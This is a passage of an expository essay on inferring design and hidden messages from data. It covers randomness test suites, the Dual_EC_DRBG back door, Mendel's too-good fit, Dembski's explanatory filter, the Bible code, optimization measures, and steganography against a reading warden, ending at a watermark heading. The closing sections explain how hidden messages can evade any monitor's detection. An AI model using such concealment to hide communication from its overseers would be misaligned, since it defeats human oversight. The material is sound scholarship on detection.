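L'Ecuyer and Simard avoid most of this problem by counting only p-values within 10^−10 of 0 or 1 as clear failures. BigCrush calculates 160 p-values, so a perfect source would clearly fail at most about once in 30 million runs. If a p-value is merely suspicious, they repeat the test on fresh output. One generator had a p-value of 0.00007 on a test, but five repeats gave values between 0.10 and 0.86, so they treated the first result as a fluke. An observer with a single intercepted string can't get fresh output, so they have to set a strict threshold from the start, which reduces the test's power. Someone who notices a pattern first and then tests for it is in an even worse position, because they have in effect run an unknown number of tests.

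Randomness tests can also calculate p-values incorrectly. Matyas, Sýs and colleagues (2021), in *A Bad Day to Die Hard*, checked a popular suite called Dieharder against 8 terabytes of quantum-generated data and found that more than half of its 110 tests produced biased p-values. SP 800-22 has a similar flaw in a test that treats each 1 as a step up and each 0 as a step down, and counts how often the walk returns to its starting height. Under the written instructions, a million-bit string fails if it has fewer than 500 returns, but about 38% of random strings of that length do. This is probably why the suite's own sample results include a p-value of zero for a string made with SHA-1, a standard cryptographic function.

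### What a pass means

Rukhin and colleagues also ran the suite on the first million binary digits of π. Every p-value they list was above 0.01, though the lowest was 0.0102. The digits passed even though a short program can print them.

An encrypted counter does as well as the digits of π. L'Ecuyer and Simard used AES, the standard block cipher, to encrypt successive numbers under a 128-bit key. The output passed BigCrush, with one slightly suspicious p-value that did not recur. Both strings have very short descriptions, but an observer who guesses that a string is π can confirm it in seconds, while confirming that a string is an encrypted counter requires the key or a way to break AES.

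The Mersenne Twister, a generator in R, SPSS and many other packages, failed only two of the BigCrush tests, but it is much less secure than that result suggests. Its internal state consists of 624 words of 32 bits, and each output is a reversible scrambling of one word. An observer who recognises the generator can therefore undo the scrambling, recover the whole state from 624 consecutive outputs, and calculate every later output exactly.

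Both failures were on tests of *linear complexity*, the length of the shortest linear rule that generates a string. Each bit of the generator's output is a fixed sum of earlier bits (keeping only whether the sum is odd or even), and the rule reaches back 19,937 steps. SP 800-22 includes a linear complexity test, but it recommends blocks of 500 to 5,000 bits. In blocks that short, the shortest linear rule is about half as long as the block, whether the block is random or comes from the Mersenne Twister. The generator's rule is detectable only in blocks of more than about 40,000 bits. An observer who suspected a linear rule but knew nothing else about the generator could work it out from about 40,000 outputs. Knowing the design reduces the number needed to 624.

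### The generator with a possible master key

In June 2006, NIST standardised a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces its history. The generator works with points on an elliptic curve, which have a rule for adding any two to get a third. Adding s copies of a point P gives the point sP. Computing sP is quick even when s has dozens of digits, but no known method can feasibly recover s from P and sP on an ordinary computer.

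The standard specified two points, P and Q. The generator keeps a secret number s, and at each step it calculates

- r = x(sP),
- the output, which is x(rQ) without its first 16 bits, and
- the next secret number, x(rP),

where x( ) is the first coordinate of a point.

Critics first found a small bias in the output. In March 2006, before NIST had approved the standard, Kristian Gjøsteen showed that the bits were more biased than the generator's proponents had acknowledged, and two months later Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko improved the attack. The missing 16 bits could take 65,536 values, and about half of these give the coordinate of a point on the curve. The exact number varies by about 128 either way between outputs, so some outputs are roughly 0.4% more likely than average. An observer who knows the curve can count the valid values for each output and would need about 600,000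 outputs for the expected evidence to reach three standard deviations. This count requires knowing the curve, so even the bias was easiest to find with the specification. NIST kept the generator in the standard. Schneier on Security's *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* judged that the bias was a cause for concern but too small to make the generator unusable.

Reading the specification led to a far more serious discovery. In August 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, pointed out that there must be a number e for which eQ = P, and that the standard did not explain where Q came from. Whoever chose the points could easily have chosen them so as to know e. That person could take one output, try all 65,536 values for the missing bits, and recover about 32,000 candidates for the point rQ. Multiplying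 the correct one by e gives

e(rQ) = r(eQ) = rP,

and the first coordinate of rP is the generator's next secret number. A little more output eliminates the wrong candidates. Shumow and Ferguson could not demonstrate this with the official Q because they did not know its e, so they substituted a Q of their own. In every trial, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the secret number. Systems often send some random numbers openly and use later ones as keys, so an eavesdropper who knew e could work out the keys.

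The generator released too much of each coordinate, which caused both the bias and the back door. But nobody could have inferred the back door from the bias alone. Schoenmakers and Sidorenko noted that releasing far fewer bits would stop their attack, and Bernstein and colleagues observe that this would also have closed the back door. If the generator had withheld 128 bits, someone who knew e would have had to try 2^128 values.

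Shumow and Ferguson said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door. Their caution was reasonable, because neither the output nor the constants could show whether anyone knew e. If a designer picks a random secret number d and sets Q = dP, then Q is as random as a point an honest designer chose another way. Every possible output has the same probability in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and even unlimited computing power would not help. An observer with that much power could calculate e, but this would not show that the designer knew it, because an e exists for every Q.

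Evidence of purpose had to come from people and documents. In October 2004, John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key". He added that Q could have been generated in a standard way, but that the NSA had blocked this idea and did not let him discuss it publicly. Kelsey later said he had not understood then why this mattered. In September 2013, newspapers reported on classified NSA memos that appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in a widely used software library.

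Comparing two versions of the standard gave another clue. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, the back door in the 2006 version was hard to exploit if users mixed in extra input, and a March 2007 revision added a step that the back door needed. Researchers did not notice until January 2014 that this step had been added later.

NIST declined to withdraw the generator in 2007 because it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number. In April 2014, after the leaks, it proposed removing the generator, and it published the final standard without it in June 2015. Barker, Feldman and Witte (2015) attribute the revision to public concern about the generator's security.

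Evidence about the generator was therefore much more useful than its output. The specification showed that a master key could exist, but only the emails and leaked memos gave reason to believe that someone had made one on purpose. Nobody has published the key. Having the evidence was also not enough. According to Bernstein and colleagues, two employees of the company Certicom had discovered the attack by January 2005, and Ferguson told the committee developing a parallel US standard about it that year.

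### Why physical sources need an explanation

A pseudorandom generator usually gets its seed from physical noise, such as fluctuations in a circuit. Tests of the output can't show that the seed was unpredictable. If a faulty device collects only 20 bits of noise and stretches them into a long string with AES, the string will pass the usual test suites, even though its seed is even easier to guess than one taken from the clock.

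NIST's standard for physical sources, SP 800-90B, therefore requires the manufacturer to explain how the source works and why its values should be unpredictable, and to estimate the *min-entropy* of each sample. This measure of entropy depends only on the probability of the most likely value. A bit that is 1 with probability 0.6 has a min-entropy of −log₂ 0.6, or about 0.74 bits. A laboratory also estimates the entropy from raw samples, taken before any processing that could disguise defects, and the source gets credit for no more entropy than the lowest estimate.

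Output tests remain necessary because the manufacturer's explanation may be wrong, or may stop being true when a component fails. The standard requires devices to keep testing their own output. For example, a source credited with a full bit of entropy per sample might raise an alarm after 21 identical bits in a row, since a working source would produce such a run from any given starting point only about one time in a million. These tests work well because engineers know some of the likely faults in advance, such as a sensor that sticks on one value, but a designer who wants to hide a weakness can avoid all of those faults.

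In April 2022, NIST (2022) decided to revise SP 800-22 and to reject its use for assessing cryptographic generators. NIST also planned to emphasize probability models of the source more in later versions of the SP 800-90 series. It had not begun drafting the new SP 800-22 at the time and does not appear to have released a draft since, so the 2010 edition is still current. A later analysis, *Testing the Tests*, lists imprecise constants, incorrect worked examples and software bugs for NIST to fix.

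### Data that fit too well

L'Ecuyer and Simard treat p-values extremely close to 1 as failures because they can mean that the output is too even. A real coin rarely gives exactly 500,000 heads in a million tosses, so a record showing that result every time would be obviously false. Rukhin and colleagues state that a sequence with a p-value of 1 appears perfectly random, which is misleading because the string 010101… gets that p-value on a test that compares the number of 0s with the number of 1s. SP 800-22 can detect excessive evenness if the observer has many sequences, because it also checks whether their p-values are spread uniformly between 0 and 1.

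The best-known example of a suspiciously good fit involves Gregor Mendel, who worked out the basic laws of inheritance by counting pea plants. His theory predicted that three quarters of certain peas would be round and the rest wrinkled. Of 7,324 peas, he counted 5,474 round ones, only 19 fewer than expected. Chance alone would bring the count at least that close about 39% of the time, so this result is unremarkable by itself, but most of his other results were close too.

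Fisher (1936), in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?*, combined Mendel's counts with the chi-squared statistic, which adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. If the theory was right and the counts were honest random samples, the total should have been about 84, give or take 13, but it was 41.6. Franklin (2019) reports Fisher's probability of such a good fit as 7 in 100,000, while Piegorsch, in *The Questions Of Fit In The Gregor Mendel Controversy*, gives about 3 in 100,000. An approximation that Fisher often used gives the first figure and a more accurate one gives the second, which seems to explain the difference.

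Fisher found a further problem in experiments where Mendel identified which plants carried a hidden trait. By Mendel's theory, 400 of 600 plants should have been carriers. He tested each plant by growing ten of its offspring, but a carrier has a 5.6% chance (0.75^10) of producing ten offspring that don't show the trait. Mendel should therefore have missed about 22 carriers and counted around 378. He reported 399, which is much closer to the number his theory predicted than to the number his method should have found. Taken alone, this is weak evidence, because a count that high would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Defenders have also suggested that Mendel grew more than ten offspring from some plants, in which case he would have missed fewer carriers.

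Fisher thought that an assistant who knew what Mendel expected might have adjusted the counts. As a student in 1911, he had suggested a more innocent explanation, that Mendel unconsciously sorted doubtful plants in favour of the theory. Mendel might also have repeated or omitted experiments that came out badly. Omitting every result more than 1.4 standard deviations from the prediction, about one in six, would halve the average squared deviation, which is roughly the shortfall that Fisher found. Omitting such results would also fit a later analysis by A. W. F. Edwards, which University of Washington lecture slides summarise. Edwards examined 69 of Mendel's comparisons and found fewer large deviations than chance should have produced.

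Whether Mendel had faked his data became a widely discussed question only in the mid-1960s, according to the University of Leeds' *Learning the right lesson from Mendel's peas*. A century after the rediscovery of Mendel's work, Fairbanks and Rytting's *Mendelian controversies* still counted the fit of the data among the five most contentious issues about it. Fisher's calculation is strong evidence that the published counts were not simple random samples from the ratios Mendel predicted. But deliberate fraud, biased sorting and selective reporting can all produce counts that fit too well, and Mendel's original records, which might have shown which was responsible, have not survived.

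## Inferring purpose from improbable patterns

An observer who has ruled out chance, as Fisher did for Mendel's counts, needs a further reason to conclude that someone designed the pattern. Philosophers have argued about this step for centuries because arguments for the existence of God depend on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Design Arguments for the Existence of God* explains that such arguments usually have three steps: observing a feature of the world, claiming that it is persuasive evidence of design, and concluding that a designer is the best explanation. The second step is the hardest to justify, and an observer with a strange signal has to justify it too.

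### Dembski's explanatory filter

The philosopher and mathematician William Dembski is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that some features of living things are the work of a designer. His 1998 book *The Design Inference* presents a general procedure for detecting design called the explanatory filter. Fitelson, Stephens and Sober set out the filter step by step in *How Not to Detect Design*.

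The observer considers regularity, chance, and design, in that order, as explanations of an event. If events of that kind are highly probable, the observer attributes the event to regularity. Otherwise, the observer attributes it to chance unless it is very improbable under the chance hypothesis and also matches a *specification*. An event that meets both conditions has *specified complexity*, and the observer concludes that it was designed.

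A specification is a pattern that the observer could have described without seeing the outcome. An archer who hits a target painted in advance shows skill, but one who shoots at a wall and then paints a target around the arrow does not. Dembski's formal condition is that if H is the chance hypothesis, E is the outcome and I is the background knowledge that supplied the pattern, then

P(E | H and I) = P(E | H).

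In other words, if chance produced the outcome, the knowledge behind the pattern should not help to predict it.

Dembski sets the threshold for "very improbable" at 10^−150 for events that could have happened anywhere at any time. He assumes the observable universe contains 10^80 particles, each able to change state 10^45 times a second for 10^25 seconds, far longer than the universe has existed. That makes 10^150 events in total. Even if every one were an attempt, chance would be unlikely to produce a specified outcome with a probability much lower than 10^−150. The probability of 499 heads in a row from a fair coin is just below the threshold. Dembski allows a higher threshold when there were fewer opportunities.

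One of his main examples had far fewer. Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic official in New Jersey, was responsible for deciding which party came first on the ballot, a position that wins extra votes. He put the Democrats first in 40 of 41 elections and said he had drawn lots each time. The probability that fair draws would favour the Democrats at least 40 times is about 1 in 52 billion, and anyone could have predicted what a cheat's record would look like. The judges rejected his explanation.

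### Objections and replies

Fitelson and colleagues agree about Caputo but not about the filter. The specification conditions allow an observer to find a matching description by brute force, for example by listing all 2.2 trillion possible records of 41 elections. One entry is sure to match, and its probability under fair draws is 1 in 2.2 trillion, so even a record of fair draws would count as more suspicious than "at least 40 Democrats" did.

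The independence condition can also keep an observer from rejecting a bad hypothesis. Suppose Smith, who smoked for thirty years, has lung cancer, and someone suggests that reading Ayn Rand helped cause it. A study finds that smokers who read Rand get lung cancer no more often than smokers who don't, which is evidence against the hypothesis. But Smith's smoking is background knowledge that changes the probability of cancer, so the condition fails and the observer cannot use the filter to reject the hypothesis.

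The filter is also supposed to eliminate every explanation based on regularity or chance, including those nobody has thought of. Kipping's unknown confounders pose the same problem. Dembski answers that an observer only has to eliminate the relevant chance hypotheses, given what is known at the time. That is reasonable, but it makes every conclusion of design provisional, whereas he had presented specified complexity as a reliable sign of design.

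Elsberry and Shallit (2009), in *Information theory, evolutionary computation, and Dembski's "complex specified information"*, examine Dembski's further claim that chance and natural laws cannot generate specified complexity. One of their objections is that he calculates probabilities in two incompatible ways. Sometimes he treats all possible outcomes as equally likely. A salt crystal then has specified complexity, because its atoms form a simple grid that random placement would almost never produce, yet nobody designed it. At other times he bases the probability on the process that produced the outcome. Salt reliably forms grids, so the crystal no longer has specified complexity, but the observer must know how an object arose before measuring its complexity.

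They also dispute his claim that evolutionary algorithms, programs that repeatedly vary candidate solutions and keep the best ones, cannot produce specified complexity. One such program, Thomas Schneider's Ev, starts with random sequences and evolves sites that a simulated protein can recognise. According to a critical article, *When ignorance applies scientific vacuity* (2006), Dembski argued that Ev's specified complexity was only apparent, because the algorithm already contained it.

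This reply is partly right, because a programmer does choose what an algorithm selects for, but it defeats the purpose of the filter. Elsberry had asked Dembski to imagine a room that returns the correct solution to a hard problem, which the person inside may have worked out by hand or got from a computer. The solution is the same either way, so an observer cannot tell from it whether its complexity is actual or apparent. If the observer needs to know the output's history to tell, its specified complexity is not a reliable sign of design.

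### Why the filter misses hidden messages

A 76-letter message enciphered like String B is 152 digits long. Random digits would produce that exact string with probability 10^−152, which is below Dembski's threshold. But an observer without the key has no independent pattern to match it to, so the filter classifies it as chance. An observer who obtained the key could specify the pattern "digits that turn into English when I subtract these" and would correctly infer design from the same string.

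Dembski accepts that the filter misses some designed objects, and claims only that the objects it flags are designed. This is a large concession for someone looking for hidden messages, because the filter misses every message in a well-made cipher. Allowing brute-force descriptions would not help, because if the observer could list every possible string, the filter would flag coin flips as well as ciphertext.

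### What a designer would have done

Fitelson and colleagues mainly object that the filter leaves out what a designer would have produced. They prefer to compare likelihoods, as in the Neyman-Pearson test. If a cheat puts the Democrats first 95% of the time, the probability of Caputo's exact record is 0.95^40 × 0.05, or about 0.0064, which is some 14 billion times its probability under fair draws. If the cheat instead favours the Republicans 95% of the time, the record is far less probable than under fair draws. The design hypothesis alone doesn't specify which party the cheat favours, so the observer has to assume something about what the designer wanted and was able to do.

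Elliott Sober, one of the three, made this his central objection to the design argument in biology. We infer a watchmaker from a watch because we know roughly what watchmakers want and can make. To compare a creator with natural selection as explanations of the eye, we would need to know what sort of eyes a creator would want, and Sober argues that we have no independent evidence of this. Assuming that the creator wanted eyes exactly as they are would make the data certain, but a similar assumption could rescue any hypothesis.

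*Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* (2022) replies that Sober's restriction on such assumptions is too strict, because it would also rule out everyday inferences that are clearly valid. Archaeologists, for example, can recognise a worked stone without knowing what it was for. But they know a great deal about what human hands can do to stone, so this example supports weak assumptions rather than none. The paper concludes that the design argument is testable and fails because it conflicts with the evidence.

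Caputo's record shows how weak the assumptions can be. Suppose the observer assumes only that he had some constant chance of putting the Democrats first, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The probability of his exact record is then

1/(41 × 42) = 1/1,722,

which is still about 1.3 billion times its probability under fair draws. Not knowing which party he favoured, or how strongly, reduces the ratio only by a factor of about 11. Radio astronomers make do with similarly weak assumptions when they look for narrowband signals, since they need aliens to have transmitters but don't need to know what the transmitters are for.

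These calculations still don't establish intent. An honest official with a faulty urn could have produced the same record with the same probability. Background knowledge counts against that explanation. Caputo was a Democrat, he knew that the first position was valuable, and he would almost certainly have noticed a faulty urn after a few dozen draws.

Weak assumptions are much less useful against a producer who avoids visible patterns. If the record had contained 21 Democrats and 20 Republicans, it would have favoured fair draws over an unknown constant bias by about five to one. If Caputo had used the order of the parties to send a message enciphered with a one-time pad, an observer without the key would have learned nothing from the record, even if they knew his aims and his method.

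### The Bible code

The best-known false discovery of a hidden message came from an experiment that seemed to specify its pattern in advance. In 1994, Doron Witztum, Eliyahu Rips and Yoav Rosenberg reported in the journal *Statistical Science* that the Hebrew text of Genesis contains references to rabbis who lived long after it was written. They looked for words spelled out by equally spaced letters, such as every fiftieth letter. Any long text contains many such words. In *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle* (1999), McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues show "mail" close to "bombs" in the manifesto of the Unabomber, who mailed bombs to his victims. But Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg claimed that related words were closer together in Genesis than chance could explain.

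They took 32 rabbis whose encyclopedia entries were one and a half to three columns long. They paired each rabbi's names and titles with his dates of birth or death, which are written in letters in Hebrew, and combined the distances between the paired words into an overall score. Then they randomly reassigned the dates among the rabbis a million times. About four in a million of these arrangements scored as well as the correct one. Because they had used four versions of the score, they multiplied this figure by four, which gave the often-quoted significance level of 1 in 60,000.

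They had already tried their method on 34 better-known rabbis, and presented the 32 as a fresh sample. The referees were baffled, and the editor published the paper as a "challenging puzzle".

McKay and colleagues traced the result to the choice of names. The encyclopedia determined which rabbis to include but not what to call them. Rabbinical literature refers to the same person by several names, nicknames and acronyms, often spelled in different ways. The experiment used fewer than half of these. A few choices could make a large difference, since the result weakened from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30 without the four rabbis who contributed most to it.

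To test how much this freedom could affect the results, McKay and Bar-Natan compiled another list of names for the same 32 rabbis. They kept 83 of the original names, dropped 20 and added 29, and they justified each change as either correct or no more doubtful than a comparable choice in the original. Their list gave a significance level of one in a million in a Genesis-length passage from the start of a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace*, but nothing unusual in Genesis itself.

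Sixteen yes-or-no choices allow 65,536 versions of an experiment. If each version gave an independent result, the best one would typically reach a significance level of about 1 in 65,000 by luck. Different versions of the rabbi experiment would overlap, so their results would not be fully independent, but the experiment involved far more than sixteen choices.

The team then looked for signs that someone had used this freedom. They varied many apparently arbitrary details of the experiment, and nearly every change weakened the result. For example, Hebrew has eight regular ways to write a date, which can be used in 255 combinations. The combination used in the experiment ranked first on two of the team's four measures and in the top six on the other two.

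The two lists of rabbis also agreed too well, much like Mendel's pea data. Their original scores differed by a factor of only 1.12. When McKay and colleagues divided the 66 rabbis into two lists at random, the typical factor was about 700, and fewer than one division in a hundred gave a factor as small as 1.12. They called the unknown process behind these oddities "tuning" and did not speculate about how it happened. They noted that tuning one part of an experiment can make other parts look tuned too.

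They also asked an independent historian, Simcha Emanuel, to compile names without consulting the published list. In the original experiment, the correct pairing had ranked in the top 0.0004% of arrangements. With Emanuel's names for the same rabbis, it ranked only in the top 23%. With a list of 26 new rabbis, it ranked in the top 40%. In a third attempt, for which Emanuel followed the spelling practices of the first published list, it ranked in the top 25%.

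Even a real code in Genesis would probably not have survived the copying of the text. Deleting ten random letters weakened the published result by an average factor of 4,000, and deleting fifty removed it. Fragments of Genesis among the Dead Sea Scrolls differ from the modern text by between one letter in 1,200 and one in 20. Even the lower rate would come to about 65 letters over the whole book.

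The pattern in the data therefore probably came from choices made by the people who compiled the list of names in the 1980s, not by whoever wrote Genesis. Randomly reassigning the dates could not expose this, because the calculation took the list as given.

### Measuring optimization

Choosing names that do well on a test is a form of optimization. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to measure how much optimization an outcome reflects. It requires a list of possible outcomes and a ranking of them from best to worst. If M of the N possible outcomes are at least as good as the one reached, the optimization power in bits is

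−log₂(M/N).

Reaching the best of 1,048,576 (2^20) options takes 20 bits of optimization, and reaching the 1,024th best takes 10. If some outcomes are naturally more common than others, the probability of doing at least as well without any optimization replaces the fraction M/N. Yudkowsky concludes that a highly optimized outcome is strong evidence that some optimization process produced it.

A commenter on the essay objected that this repeats a familiar mistake about p-values. If any optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though an outcome at least that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries. As in the Caputo case, the observer has to consider what the alternative hypothesis predicts.

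The measure also depends on knowing the ranking. Yudkowsky asks how we could know that a random-looking string of 30 coin flips was not exactly what some mind wanted. Any of the billion or so possible strings has 30 bits of optimization power under a ranking that puts it first. Like the archer who paints a target around an arrow, an observer who chooses the ranking afterwards can make any outcome the best one.

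Yudkowsky's answer is to count the bits needed to describe the ranking. Supposing that a mind with certain goals is at work must shorten the description of the data by more bits than it takes to describe the mind and its goals. A ranking that merely singles out one string of 30 flips takes about 30 bits to describe, so it saves nothing. An explanation in terms of goals must also do better than mechanical explanations. If all 30 flips are heads, "it wants heads" is a short description, but "it always lands heads" is just as short and doesn't require a mind.

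This is close to measuring Kolmogorov complexity. A missing key causes the same difficulty, because describing the key to String B takes as many bits as describing the string itself.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a way to calculate whether a system is better described by a goal or by a mechanism. It describes a *device* by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an *agent* by a goal that the agent pursues more or less efficiently. A thermostat fits both descriptions about equally well. A program that plays Go well has a very complicated rule, but its goal of winning is simple to state.

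The observer first gives agents and devices equal probability, then uses Bayes' rule to compare how well each class predicts the observed behaviour. Within each class, the general version of the method favours simple explanations. A goal that takes ℓ bits to describe starts with a weight of about 2^−ℓ, so a complicated goal has to predict the behaviour much better than a simple one to end up with more weight. This stops the observer from explaining any behaviour by inventing a goal to fit it.

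Orseau and colleagues tested a simplified version on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The only possible goals were to reach one of the balloons, all weighted equally. A device chose its next move from its last move and what was in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the calculation favoured an agent by about 900 to 1. When it ran in circles, the calculation favoured a device by more than 200 million to 1. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the necessary 36, the calculation still favoured an agent by about 100,000 to 1, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

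The method depends heavily on having the right kind of goal on its list. In one trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. From that one path, the calculation favoured an agent by about 700 trillion to 1 when it allowed agents to change goals, but favoured a device by about a trillion to 1 when it did not.

A triangle that moved at random for 100 steps got a 92% probability of being a device and an 8% probability of being an agent. The calculation included only these two explanations, and neither explained the path well. A model that treated all four moves as equally likely at each step would have predicted the path about 20 times better than the device model did.

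If someone had used those 100 moves to encode an encrypted message, the path would have looked just as random, and the calculation would typically have given similar probabilities. Adding the right goal to the list would help only if the observer could specify the key. With a 128-bit key, that goal would start with a weight of at most 2^−128. A long message could provide enough evidence to outweigh this low starting weight if its text had some predictable structure, but the observer would first have to find the key.

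### Disturbing the system

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an *optimizing system* without using a list of goals. Such a system tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so after a disturbance. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still arrives at 1.41421 by a different route. Moving billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because if someone disturbs one of them, they come to rest in a different arrangement from the one they would otherwise have reached.

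Yudkowsky's measure applies to a finished outcome, whereas Flint's test requires the observer to disturb the process or watch something else disturb it. But the observer doesn't need to know the target beforehand, because they can identify it as the state the system keeps returning to. This also prevents the observer from choosing a target to fit a single result.

A ball in a valley is an optimizing system too, because it rolls back to the bottom after a push. So is a tree, which can grow again from its stump. Flint accepts both examples and treats optimization as a matter of degree. A barrier would stop the ball from rolling down, but a robot programmed to get it to the bottom could lift it over. Recovery from many kinds of disturbance is therefore a sign of stronger optimization. It doesn't show that anyone intended the result, since a tree can recover without anyone having designed it.

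An observer cannot apply the test to String B, because a finished string doesn't repair itself when someone changes a digit. The observer has to disturb whoever or whatever is producing the output. This can work even when the output is unreadable. If an observer jams an encrypted radio link and the transmitter moves to another frequency and sends again, the system is clearly built to get something through. An astronomer watching a distant star cannot disturb it in this way.

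Even an observer who can interfere may not recognise the recovery. If the sender encrypts the message again with a fresh key after each interruption, the system returns every time to the same target of delivering the message. But the observer sees a new random-looking string each time, much as billiard balls settle into a different arrangement after each disturbance. The recovery would be visible only at the recipient's end, if the recipient acted on the message.

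## Detecting watermarks and hidden messages in natural-looking text

Encryption hides a message's content but not its existence, and a page of random digits looks suspicious because few people have an innocent reason to post one. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, recount that postal censors in the Second World War crossed out long strings of digits, and often deleted innocent-looking sentences at random in case they hid something. A sender who wants to avoid suspicion needs *steganography*, which hides a message inside an ordinary-looking one to conceal its existence. Randomness tests don't help against it, because ordinary letters and photographs are also far from random, so the observer has to know what ordinary outputs look like.

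### The prisoners and the warden

In 1983, the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described the problem using two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who are planning an escape. They can communicate only through a warden who reads everything they send. If the warden finds any sign of a code, both go into solitary confinement. Alice and Bob share a secret key, and the warden may know their method but not the key.

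The warden has to show that a hidden message exists but, unlike a codebreaker, doesn't have to read it. The warden also has to let innocent letters through, so the task is again to choose between two distributions. P is now the distribution of innocent letters, and Q is the distribution of letters with hidden messages.

Christian Cachin proposed measuring the prisoners' security by how far apart these distributions are. A system is ε-secure if

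D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)) ≤ ε.

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence with P and Q swapped, so it averages over innocent letters instead of altered ones.

A small ε limits every possible warden, because a verdict can't contain more evidence than the letter it is based on. Suppose the warden has a false-alarm rate of a and a power of b. The verdict has only two outcomes, "flag" and "pass", and the divergence between its distributions under P and Q can't exceed the divergence between the letters themselves. Therefore

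a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) ≤ ε.

For a warden who never punishes innocent prisoners, a is 0 and the inequality becomes b ≤ 1 − e^(−ε). If ε is 0.01, this warden can catch at most 1% of altered letters. Accepting a 1% false-alarm rate raises the limit to only about 3.1%. Both limits hold no matter how much computing power the warden has.

The limit is tight. If Alice sends an ordinary letter 99% of the time and a page of digits otherwise, ε is about 0.01, and a warden who flags only pages of digits catches 1% of her messages.

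The warden's chances improve with more letters. If the letters are independent, their divergences add up, so 100 letters with an ε of 0.01 each have a total of 1. A warden who never raises a false alarm could then detect at most 63% of such correspondences. With 500 letters, the limit is over 99%. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* notes that for long streams of symbols Cachin required only that the divergence per symbol tend to zero, which is a much weaker guarantee than a limit on the total. If the divergence were 0.001 per symbol, the total for a million symbols would be 1,000, which would allow the warden to be almost certain whether the stream contained a hidden message.

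If ε is zero, P and Q are the same and the warden can only guess, as with a one-time pad. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) calls such a system perfectly secure, but points out that nobody knows the exact distribution of digital media such as photographs, so all practical systems are imperfect.

Hopper and colleagues gave a computational version of the definition. Their warden can sample any number of innocent messages, then examines a second source that either hides messages chosen by the warden or sends ordinary ones of the same length. The system is secure if no polynomial-time warden has more than a negligible advantage in telling which the source is doing, even if a warden with unlimited time would always succeed. Hopper and colleagues proved that secure systems exist if one-way functions do, provided the channel is unpredictable enough. But their proof gives the sender a perfect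 sampler of innocent messages, which they call the weakest point of their systems. A person acting as the sampler can't write several independent versions of the same letter, and a real warden could exploit that. Message arrival times could also give the sender away.

### The square root law

When a system for hiding messages is imperfect, the amount a sender can hide safely grows only with the square root of the amount sent, so extra volume helps the warden more than the sender. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, dates the first suggestion of such a limit to an empirical study in 2004 and the first proof to 2006.

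Ker's simplest version can be worked through with numbers. Suppose a photograph supplies n independent bits, and in innocent photographs 55% of them are 1s. The hidden message is encrypted, so its bits are 1s half the time. If the sender uses m of the n bits, the expected number of 1s falls by 0.05m. The number of 1s in an innocent photograph varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.5√n. The shortfall therefore reaches three standard deviations when

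m = 30√n.

In a collection of a million bits, the shortfall reaches three standard deviations when 30,000 of them, or 3%, are hidden bits. In a collection of 100 million, it reaches that level at 300,000 hidden bits, or only 0.3%. A sender who kept using 3% of the larger collection would cause a shortfall of 30 standard deviations.

Cachin's measure limits what any test can detect, including counting 1s. In this example, the divergence is about 0.005 × m²/n. If m grows in proportion to √n, the divergence stays constant, and so does the limit on what any warden can detect. If m is 1,000 and n is a million, a warden who never raises a false alarm can catch at most 0.5% of senders, whatever test they use. If m grows any faster than √n, counting 1s will eventually expose the sender with near certainty. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives the same rule in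 another form, that four times as much material allows only twice as many hidden bits at the same risk.

Neighbouring pixels in a real photograph aren't independent. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, proved the square root law for material in which each element depends on the one before. Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, tested four detection methods on covers and hidden messages of various sizes and found that detectability closely followed a square root law.

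The square root law isn't universal. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking it "with a pinch of salt", because some models allow the hidden amount to grow in proportion to the volume sent. These models make different assumptions about what a realistic sender can do. A sender who knows P exactly can match it, and then extra volume gives the warden no evidence. In *The square root law of steganography* (2017), Ker distinguishes the law as a theorem from the rule of thumb, which he considers a robust guide for imperfect systems.

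The warden also has to know P. Suppose the warden believes that 55% of innocent bits are 1s, but Alice's camera actually produces 54.9%. In a million bits, an innocent photograph would have about 1,000 fewer 1s than the warden expects, or two standard deviations. More data makes this mistake worse. In 100 million bits, the shortfall would be about 20 standard deviations, and the warden would punish Alice for sending innocent photographs.

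A warden who can collect innocent photographs from the same camera is in a much better position. Comparing 100 million suspect bits with 100 million innocent ones multiplies the standard deviation by only √2, so the shortfall reaches three standard deviations at about 42√n hidden bits instead of 30√n. In *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (2010), Ker showed that, with a suitable formal definition of the problem, a parallel to the square root law holds when the detector's knowledge is imperfect. Combining evidence from many separate photographs is harder, because the sender can choose how to divide a message among them. In 2010, Ker called finding good ways to combine such evidence a very practical unsolved problem.

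### Watermarks that no feasible test can find

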